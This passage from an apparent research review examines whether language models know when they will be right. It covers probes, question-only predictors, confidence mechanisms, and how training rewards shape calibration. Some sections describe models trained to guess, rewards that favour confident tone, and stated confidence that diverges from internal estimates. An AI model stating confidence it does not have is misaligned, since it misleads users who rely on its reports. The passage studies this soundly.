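### Predicting success from the question alone

On trivia itself, the wording-only predictor did slightly better than the probe, even though it had no access to the model's activations. A good AUROC on familiar kinds of question is therefore no evidence of self-knowledge.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question. They describe several shortcuts a probe can use. A model may be weaker in some subjects than in others. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some answer keys are incomplete, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have them. For example, a key that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers wrong.

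To estimate the total effect, they had a text model with only 22.7 million parameters read the questions, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would succeed. A model that small has little knowledge of its own, and it contains no information about Llama. They then removed yes-or-no questions, or tested on topics that were absent from training, and compared the results with a probe on Llama's own activations:

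| Question set | Small text model | Probe on Llama | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaRel | .83 | .89 | .06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | .58 | .70 | .13 |
| Mintaka | .67 | .77 | .10 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no questions | .62 | .73 | .11 |
| Explain (longer answers) | .69 | .85 | .15 |
| Explain, new topics | .62 | .69 | .07 |

On ParaRel, the small model came within .06 of the probe. Both dropped sharply on new topics, so much of the original AUROC of .89 came from recognising topics. The probe still led in every row, and Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the model's awareness of itself. The lead is better seen as an upper limit on that awareness, because a larger outside model might detect features of a question that the small one misses. Subtracting one AUROC from another also assumes that the two kinds of information add up.

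Another large language model is a fairer outside predictor. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own success and each other's on MMLU exam questions. When the predictor also saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models. Qwen answers more of the questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%), so it can spot more mistakes. When the predictor saw only the question and had to predict success in advance, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting itself, with reported accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen.

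Those accuracies are weak evidence, though. Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would have been equally accurate. Two predictors that had learned nothing would also have tied. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and without training, which strengthens the evidence, but AUROC is a better test than accuracy when most answers are right.

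Their more practical result is a single predictor trained on the records of eight models. The predictor, a version of the small model Qwen 3 8B, received each question and answer along with the name of the model that wrote the answer. For answers by Llama 3 70B, it had an AUROC of .85, compared with .58 for Llama's own P(true). For Qwen 3 8B's answers, it had an AUROC of .867, compared with .835 for a version trained only on Qwen 3 8B's record. The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many graded answers, so this is not a direct test of self-knowledge. But it does show that combining a model's track record with those of other models can improve predictions more than any advantage the model gains by judging itself.

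*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage to self-prediction on a related task. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each did equally well whether trained to predict itself or the other model.

### Errors that look like memories

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to probes in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may name a birthplace at random. But a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say he was born there (he was born in Honolulu), and this error comes from the same kind of association that produces correct facts.

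To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed the error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

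Probes on Llama separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of .91 to .93, depending on which activations they used, but separated correct answers from associated errors with AUROCs of only .58 to .69. The probability of the answer's words did worse on both, with AUROCs of .86 for unassociated errors and .49 for associated errors. Mistral showed the same pattern.

Unassociated errors were five times as common as associated ones in Llama's results, so a probe tested on all errors together would look better than it is on the associated errors, which are the deceptive ones. The proportion of each depends on how famous the subject is. For the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, which means nearly three in ten mistakes were deceptive. Because people ask more about famous subjects, users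 may encounter deceptive errors more often than tests on obscure facts suggest.

Training was also less effective for associated errors. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on questions that led to associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones.

An AUROC of .69 is above chance, so the activations contain some information about associated errors. The finding is also compatible with a limited form of self-knowledge. Recall is a useful though fallible sign of success, and models don't all remember the same things. If a model's activations show whether it is retrieving a particular fact, they may contain information that another model can't get from the question.

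### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such privileged knowledge exists, and they argue that earlier comparisons could have missed it. Their main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (GSM1K, which contains school word problems, and the harder MATH).

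For each model, one probe was trained to predict the model's success from its own activations at the end of the question. Other probes predicted the same model's success from the activations of the other two models, or of a text model of similar size. The probes used activations from every fifth layer, and their AUROCs were averaged over layers. If a model has privileged knowledge, the probe on its own activations should beat the best of the outside probes.

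On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations mostly didn't predict its success better than another model's activations did. In mathematics, no model had an advantage in predicting its own success. On factual questions, only Gemma did, but its activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent the questions better.

But any two of these models either both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose a probe on each model's activations could predict that model's success perfectly, and models A and B got the same result 80% of the time. B's probe would then predict A's results correctly 80% of the time without any information from inside A. Real signals are much noisier, so A's own probe has a smaller advantage, which can disappear if B also represents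 the difficulty of the questions better than A does.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. But they trained the probes on all the questions, because an outside probe trained only on these disagreements could have learned that A always fails when B succeeds, and reversed B's signal.

On these questions, all three models' own probes beat the outside ones on all three factual sets, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers then repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, which also made the competition harder for the other three. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a model's own probe than for the best outside probe in that repeat:

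| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | +.023 | +.034 | +.025 | −.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +.032 | +.018 | +.020 | −.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +.016 | +.015 | +.015 | −.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | .000 | +.022 | +.015 | −.009 |

All the advantages on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's is. In mathematics, no model gained from its own activations. On GSM1K, the three smaller models' own probes were worse than the outside ones by .09 to .15 when each probe used its best layer. However, each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of those problems.

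The researchers describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC of 1, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Gemma's lead of .034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, so the outside probe scores about .50 and Gemma's own about .53. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the lead to .081, with Gemma's own probe at about .56. A probe on the model's own activations is therefore only slightly better than guessing on the questions where self-knowledge would be most useful.

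The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe on B's activations may have learned to treat signs of B's success as signs of A's, and the researchers then tested it only on questions where those signs are misleading. Some of A's lead could come from the resulting mistakes. But the probe could make these mistakes only if B's activations contained information about B's own success, which would still be evidence of model-specific knowledge. The same selection of questions produced no lead in mathematics, so selection alone can't create one.

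Ashuach and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to what makes a question hard in each. Whether a model can name the author of an obscure novel depends on what it picked up in training, and two models of the same size may have learned different things. The difficulty of a mathematics problem lies mostly in its structure, which any capable model can detect from the text. The layer-by-layer results fit this account. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the earliest layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, roughly where other research locates the retrieval of facts, and then grew. In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

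They also reduced each question to its names and nouns and had the model read only those. Probes on the factual sets kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance skill. This means much of what the probes detect is how familiar the model is with the things mentioned. Probes on GSM1K dropped to chance, presumably because difficulty there depends on how the quantities relate, but those on MATH kept 76%, perhaps because words like "eigenvalue" indicate an advanced topic.

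Timing could also explain the difference. The probes read the activations at the end of the question. For a factual question, the model may already have retrieved the answer by then, and it had only 32 tokens to give it. For a mathematics problem, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of working, and nearly all of that was still to come. Private information about a calculation may appear only once the model has started it. Probing the activations during the working would test this.

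The small advantage on factual questions helps explain the behavioural results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' self-ratings predicted success somewhat better for recall than for reasoning, and that an outside model's difficulty ratings contained most of the useful information in the self-ratings. We would expect both findings if most of the information is public and a little of it, mainly about memory, is private. Nobody has yet run the test for coding on questions where models disagree.

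### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

Probes find information in the activations, but they don't show where a model's stated confidence comes from. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated this by changing activations and observing the effect on the stated confidence. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. Its ratings were fairly good, with an AUROC of .71 and an ECE of .12.

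The model might compute its confidence only at the final colon, from the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result and retrieve it when asked. A model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If confidence is present there, the model has computed it without being asked.

The researchers first found the direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence trials and shifted the activations along it. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35 when they shifted activations at the final colon, and there was no effect at the token right after the line break.

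They then replaced the activations at the line break of a high-confidence trial with those from a low-confidence trial about a different question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. A swap between two high-confidence trials had no such effect, so the transferred activations included a level of confidence and not just the content of an answer.

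Finally, the researchers blocked the paths that carry information between tokens. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed the stated rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed it in about 21%. With a longer prompt, this second block had no effect either, which the researchers attribute to information taking other routes through the extra text. They regard storage and retrieval as the main mechanism, but not necessarily the only one.

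The stored signal contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interfering with the activations just before the answer, which determine its first word, had no effect on the rating. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated it. This evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate than the word probabilities, whose average predicted correctness with an AUROC of .75, slightly better than the stated confidence did.

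The signal appeared in the same place in Qwen 2.5 7B, in the reasoning model Magistral Small, and in Gemma on mathematics and exam questions. Probes could also read correctness at several positions where changing the activations didn't affect the stated confidence, so a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it.

### The gap between probes and stated confidence

Some researchers go further and argue that models internally represent how likely they are to be right, but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times to measure a success rate for each question. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe's output correlated .80 with this rate. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated.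 The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below .04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. They conclude that stated confidence is largely detached from the model's internal estimate of its accuracy.

A right angle between probes is weaker evidence than it sounds. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the directions and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together, the correlation between the probes' outputs is

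$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

This equals the cosine only if all the activations vary equally and independently. For example, if two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second, but their outputs are identical.

Miao and Ungar avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the same measure across prompts. When a model only rated its chance of success, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were slightly aligned, with a cosine of up to .26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the directions were opposed, with a cosine as low as −.63. This could help explain why Xu and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates when they left out the answers. It doesn't easily fit Kale's results, in which both stated confidence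 and probes usually improved a little after the model answered.

A more direct approach is to compare how well stated confidence and probes of internal states predict success, and the results vary. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that probes on two reasoning models beat stated confidence in both calibration and AUROC, including on new sets of questions. In those models, the activations contained information about which answers were right that the stated confidence did not reflect.

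*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe of a model's internal states with the model's stated probabilities on questions about future events. The probe had the lower ECE (.044 against .093), but the AUROCs were nearly the same (.756 and .758). The stated probabilities ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did and were too high only at the top of the scale, where the model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%. Because the researchers had fitted the probe to known outcomes, a fair test of calibration would first rescale the stated probabilities using the same outcomes.

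*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found little hidden knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only .59. After the researchers controlled for two measures of the model's confidence, the information about correctness in these activations did not improve predictions of when the model would decline to answer.

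A model's stated confidence may be less informative when the mistake is in its intermediate steps. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect that a calculation was using corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended on whether the final answer looked plausible. A user who sees only the stated confidence would get no warning of an error that probes can detect.

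## How training shapes stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is text like any other it writes, so training determines which numbers it tends to give. Different stages of training may push those numbers in different directions.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. Its penalty for each token is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a certain word ends a certain kind of sentence 30% of the time, the model minimises its average penalty by giving that word a probability of 30%. This stage therefore favours calibrated probabilities, but only about what text comes next. When a person writes "I'm 90% sure", the number describes that person's knowledge. A model that copies the phrase has learned how people talk about certainty, which may have little to do with its own chance of being right.

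Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model imitates examples of good replies. Developers also ask people to compare replies, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as rewards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two ways this could cause overconfidence. Leng and colleagues found that the scoring models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the model putting too much probability on one preferred answer and neglecting others that may be right. For mathematics and coding, developers can also use a program to check each result and reward the correct ones.

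### Base models and assistants

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU exam questions. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. They took one measure of confidence from the probability of the answer letter. For another, they showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked for the chance, as a percentage, that it was correct. These are averages over the six models:

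| Version | Accuracy | ECE, answer probabilities | ECE, stated percentages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 68.1% | .06 | .39 |
| Tuned, no chat format | 71.8% | .19 | .55 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | .22 | .61 |

Tuning raised the ECE of the answer probabilities by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy also rose, which would have reduced overconfidence if confidence had stayed the same. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. In the chat format it got 58% of the questions right with an ECE of .42, about what it would get by putting 100% on every answer. (The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but Gemma's Brier score is too high for that and fits the chosen answer alone.)

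The stated percentages were poor even before tuning. Because three of every four options were wrong, much of this error comes from the model agreeing with whatever answer the prompt contains. A base model can therefore have well-calibrated answer probabilities and still state its confidence poorly.

These figures don't show whether tuning damages discrimination, since ECE can rise while AUROC stays the same. They also don't show which stage of post-training is responsible, because each tuned version went through all of its developer's stages.

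### The same answer in someone else's turn

The researchers suspected that models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. To test this, they showed each model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. In one version the answer stood in the assistant's turn, and in the other it stood in the user's. The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer stood in the assistant's turn:

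| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

For the open models, ECE was also .10 to .26 higher in the assistant's turn. Stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 35 for Qwen3 30B. They also rose on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without options, by averages of 7.5 to 20 points.

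In the main experiment, the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn, one at a time, including the ones the model would have rejected. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had good reason to give it. That inference would be sensible in an ordinary conversation, but it was false here because the models hadn't chosen the answers. The wording may also have contributed, since one version of the percentage question used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

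Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn reduces the model's overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. A model's confidence in the four answer options should add up to 100%, because only one can be right. Depending on the measure, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

The effect may help explain why Barkan and colleagues' Claude Sonnet agents became more confident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues' separate reviewers became less confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers, so it is still unclear whether models favour their own essays in the same way.

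### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should always guess. If it also states a confidence, the reward is the same whether it states 5% or 99%, so the reward doesn't train it to state the lower number.

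One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave 0 points for "I don't know" and took away $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the prompt. With a chance $p$ of being right, an answer is worth giving when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a mistake costs 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In practice this worked badly. The model declined about as often whatever the threshold, and it declined too often even when mistakes cost nothing.

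A more successful method scores the stated confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The other term is smallest, at zero, when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true probability. If the chance of success is 60%, the average penalty is 0.40 points for stating 100% and 0.24 for stating 60%.

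Squaring the error is essential here. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $y$, its average would be $p + q(1-2p)$, and the model would do best to state 100% whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

Without the reward for being correct, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the reward, a model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, an honest 50% answer earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ points on average, less than the 0 points for a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence.

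Wu and colleagues arrive at the same squared-error formula by averaging their threshold rewards (rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) over all values of $t$. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a squared error from the reward for correctness. *CALIBER* (2026) sets separate targets for confidence before reasoning (how often the model solves the question) and after reasoning (whether this particular answer is right).

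### Training in one domain and testing in another

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small base model, on math problems, then tested it on math and on five other question sets covering facts, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE, AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.1% | .39, .56 | 47.8% | .45, .53 |
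| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | .26, .47 | 52.5% | .49, .52 |
| With squared-error penalty | 72.7% | .10, .67 | 50.9% | .25, .60 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE in mathematics because the model made fewer mistakes in the domain it was trained on, not because its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE in each column is close to its error rate, as it would be if the model stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, and its AUROC is no better than guessing. The squared-error penalty improved both measures in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, elsewhere. A separate classifier trained to predict the model's success did better in mathematics, with an AUROC of .78, but reached only .55 on the other sets.

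When the researchers trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several passages, the penalty cut calibration error (ECE) from .37 to .03 on that set, but only from .46 to .21 on six others. Discrimination (AUROC) improved about as much on the other sets as on HotpotQA, rising from .50 to almost .70 in both cases.

In a harder test, Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics and then asked it obscure factual questions from SimpleQA. It answered about 6% correctly both before and after training. Its AUROC rose from .56 to .70, and its calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) fell from .82 to .46. With so few right answers, an error of .46 means its average confidence was still around 50%.

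The fall in calibration error is weak evidence on its own, because any general drop in confidence reduces it on questions this hard. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that something useful carried over. But the researchers don't report the stated confidence of a model trained on the same mathematics with an ordinary reward, so some of the gain may have come from practice at mathematics rather than from the penalty.

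The critic, a network that learns during training to predict the reward, was very well calibrated in mathematics, with an error of .06. On the factual questions it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of .73, but its calibration error was .67. Confidence levels learned on one kind of problem can be far too high on another, even if the ranking remains useful.

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 8B on either mathematics or code, then tested each copy on both to measure transfer between the domains. The last two columns give ECE and AUROC.

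| Trained on | Tested on | Right-or-wrong reward | With squared-error penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | .199, .775 | .159, .831 |
| Code | Mathematics | .335, .734 | .170, .815 |
| Code | Code | .182, .753 | .075, .815 |
| Mathematics | Code | .315, .721 | .228, .792 |

Models trained with the penalty on one domain ranked their answers in the other almost as well as models trained on that other domain. Calibration carried over well from code to mathematics but poorly from mathematics to code, where the ECE was three times that of the model trained on code. The penalty still gave a lower ECE than the right-or-wrong reward in every row.

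Their own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the relative probability of the two as the model's confidence. It avoids written numbers because models tend to write only a few different values. Training adjusts the probability directly. CREDO had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in each domain when it was trained on that domain. In mathematics, the ECE was .103 after training on mathematics and .117 after training on code. On code, it was .064 after training on code and .138 after training on mathematics.

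### Whether longer reasoning helps

Developers also train many models to reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with ordinary assistant versions from the same families on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination. This advantage didn't depend on getting more answers right. On one factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but its ECE was lower (.21 against .25) and its AUROC was higher (.72 against .64).

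Qwen3 32B should be the cleanest comparison because the same model can reason at length or not. But the published results for its reasoning mode are identical to those of another model, QwQ, in all 16 figures, so one set is probably a copying error. In a more useful test, the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and asked the model for its confidence. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they went on, but the ordinary models didn't. Removing the passages where a model tried alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse.

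Other studies find that reasoning doesn't help, or does harm. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* asked nine reasoning models to estimate figures such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider, but they didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

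These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons and used different tasks. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models with different training, while the estimation study varied the effort of the same models. Reasoning can reveal another possible answer to a quiz question or an error in a calculation, but it can't supply a survey result that the model never learned. This fits the finding that reasoning models did better on LifeEval, since its life-expectancy questions give a model something to work out.

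The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities in most cases but improved the ECE of agreement between repeated answers in all 16 comparisons. This is probably because the reasoning text makes the model almost certain to give a particular final answer, whether or not it is right, while repeated attempts can still reach different conclusions.

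Stated confidence may also depend on how the reasoning is phrased. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases that tend to make a model overconfident, and suppressing them improved calibration. Models often state high confidence in a wrong answer even after writing that they can't decide between two options.

The evidence that long reasoning itself causes overconfidence is weaker. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, base this claim on 47 trick questions, but the expected calibration error (ECE) they report for Llama 3.1 8B falls from .104 to .015 as reasoning gets longer. They also report overconfidence above .25 throughout, which contradicts those values because ECE can't be smaller than overall overconfidence.

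Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty improves calibration only modestly compared with rewarding accurate confidence. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, reflection lowered expected calibration error (ECE) only from .37 to .34 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The model trained with the squared-error penalty had an ECE of .09 without reflection and .03 with it.

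### What a domain gap may record

In Fan and colleagues' table, two models that began as the same Qwen3 8B and were trained with a right-or-wrong reward showed opposite domain gaps. The model trained on mathematics had a lower ECE in mathematics than on code, and the model trained on code had a lower ECE on code. A researcher who tested only one of them could report that language models are better calibrated in mathematics, or in coding. Accuracy can't explain the gap in the model trained on code, because that model solved about 58% of the coding tasks and 56% of the mathematics problems. Its ECE on code varied a good deal between training runs, however, and the difference in AUROC was much smaller (.753 against .734).

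A gap in discrimination between subjects can also have several causes. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Yoon and colleagues' ordinary models had an average AUROC of .75 in mathematics and .62 in other subjects. For the reasoning models, leaving out the duplicated results, the averages were .82 and .66. In Cacioli's atlas, by contrast, formal reasoning came last, but the prompt there didn't ask models to work anything out first. Rewards for mathematics during training may have contributed to the higher scores in mathematics. The answer options may have contributed too, because a calculated number that isn't among them is a sign of an error. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models lowered their confidence from 95% to 85% in such cases.

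Zell and Krizan used feedback to explain why people assess some of their skills more accurately than others. People usually get this feedback from the activity itself. Unlike a human upbringing, a model's training gives automatic rewards in the domains its developer chose, often because answers there are easy to check.

Training complicates the comparison between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Developers can reward programs for passing tests, but they depend more on ratings for essays, and raters may favour a confident tone. If a model overrates its essays more than its programs, the cause may be the nature of essays or the rewards it received for them. To separate these causes, researchers could train copies of one base model to predict scores on essays and on programs, using the same penalty for inaccurate confidence, and see whether the gap remains.

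## What a shared pattern says about a shared cause

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks, and language models do too. It is tempting to conclude that the same process produces the pattern in both. But one pattern can have several causes, and how far a shared pattern supports a shared process depends on how likely the pattern would be without one:

$$\frac{P(\text{same process}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{same process})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{same process})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{different})}$$

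Suppose someone thinks a shared process and unrelated processes are equally likely. If a shared process would always produce a hard-easy effect in models, and unrelated processes would produce one 95% of the time, finding the effect raises the probability of a shared process only from 50% to about 51%. The effect may well be that common, since Merkle showed that almost any forecaster will exhibit it under realistic assumptions.

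### A predictor that knows only difficulty

A program could predict a model's success on a new question without any information about that model. It would need only records of how often people and models in general get various kinds of question right, and it would return the usual success rate for questions of that kind.

Suppose answerers in general get 70% of a set of questions right, while a weak model solves 40% and a strong model solves 80%. If both models rely on the program, both predict 70% on average, so the weak model overestimates its score by 30 points and the strong one underestimates its score by 10. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger pattern, including the larger error among weak performers, even though neither model has any insight into itself.

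The program also produces a hard-easy effect if it sometimes misclassifies difficulty. Suppose typical answerers have a success rate of 50% on half the questions and 90% on the other half, and the program classifies three-quarters of each kind correctly. A quarter of the questions it classifies as hard are actually easy, so the success rate for that group is .75 × 50 + .25 × 90 = 60%, and the program predicts 60% for each question in it. By the same reasoning, it predicts 80% for the questions it classifies as easy. Its predictions therefore average 65% for the hard questions, 15 points too high, and 75% for the easy ones, 15 points too low.

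Difficulty may be easier to see in some domains than in others. The number of digits shows how hard a multiplication is, but a short legal question may depend on an exception that its wording doesn't reveal. This table gives the program's results for a typical answerer when the same mix of hard and easy questions is more or less easy to recognise:

| Program recognises difficulty | Overconfidence, hard questions | Overconfidence, easy questions | AUROC |
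| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0 | 0 | .74 |
| Three times in four | +15 | −15 | .62 |
| No better than chance | +20 | −20 | .50 |

If each row were a domain, the answerer would seem to have good self-knowledge in one and none in another. The ECE is 0 in every row because the answerer answers correctly 60% of the questions it rates at 60%, and likewise for every other rating. Even a perfectly calibrated answerer can therefore show a strong hard-easy effect when researchers group questions by their true difficulty. The program has no motive to look competent, so none of these patterns requires one.

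*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares this kind of prediction to that of a teacher who expects a wrong answer whenever a problem is hard. The teacher will often be right without watching the student. In the closest real case, two large models that Xiao and colleagues trained predicted each other's success from the question alone about as well as they predicted their own, though the test was weak.

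However, the program's errors cancel out for a typical answerer, so it doesn't explain why models are overconfident on average, unless the models are weaker than the answerers in its records. It also gives every answer to a question the same rating, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Resemblance question by question

A more detailed resemblance might seem to be better evidence of a shared process. Cash and colleagues found that people and chatbots tended to be overconfident on the same questions in a set of 30 about an unnamed university. Across those questions, people's average overconfidence correlated with that of each of four chatbots at between .51 and .67. The researchers take this as a sign of some cognitive and metacognitive similarity.

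The difficulty-only program would give the same result. Accuracy on these questions also correlated between people and chatbots (.50 to .71), so the same questions tended to be hard for both. If confidence varies less than accuracy in both groups, both will be most overconfident on those questions, however they produce their confidence ratings.

On the 22 trivia questions, people and chatbots found different questions hard, and people's overconfidence was almost unrelated to the chatbots' (correlations of .01 to .11). Most pairs of chatbots still resembled each other, with correlations of .41 to .83. This pattern fits both the difficulty explanation and a shared process working on different knowledge, so the correlations don't distinguish between them.

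### Noise, motives and imitation

Michael and colleagues discuss two explanations of human overconfidence that lead to different expectations about models. If people overrate themselves because they want to feel or seem competent, models might do better, since they presumably lack such motives. If confidence is just a noisy signal of accuracy, any fallible judge should show similar biases. They found a strong hard-easy effect in models and attribute it to noise. (One of them, Don Moore, also worked on the quiz study that traced the effect in students to imperfect information.)

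Their result is good evidence that the hard-easy effect doesn't require human motives. We can conclude less from it about people, whose motives may add to an effect that noise would produce anyway. Training could also give models something that works like a motive. Michael and colleagues note that human raters may prefer confident answers. A reward for sounding sure could affect a model's self-ratings much as a wish to impress affects a person's.

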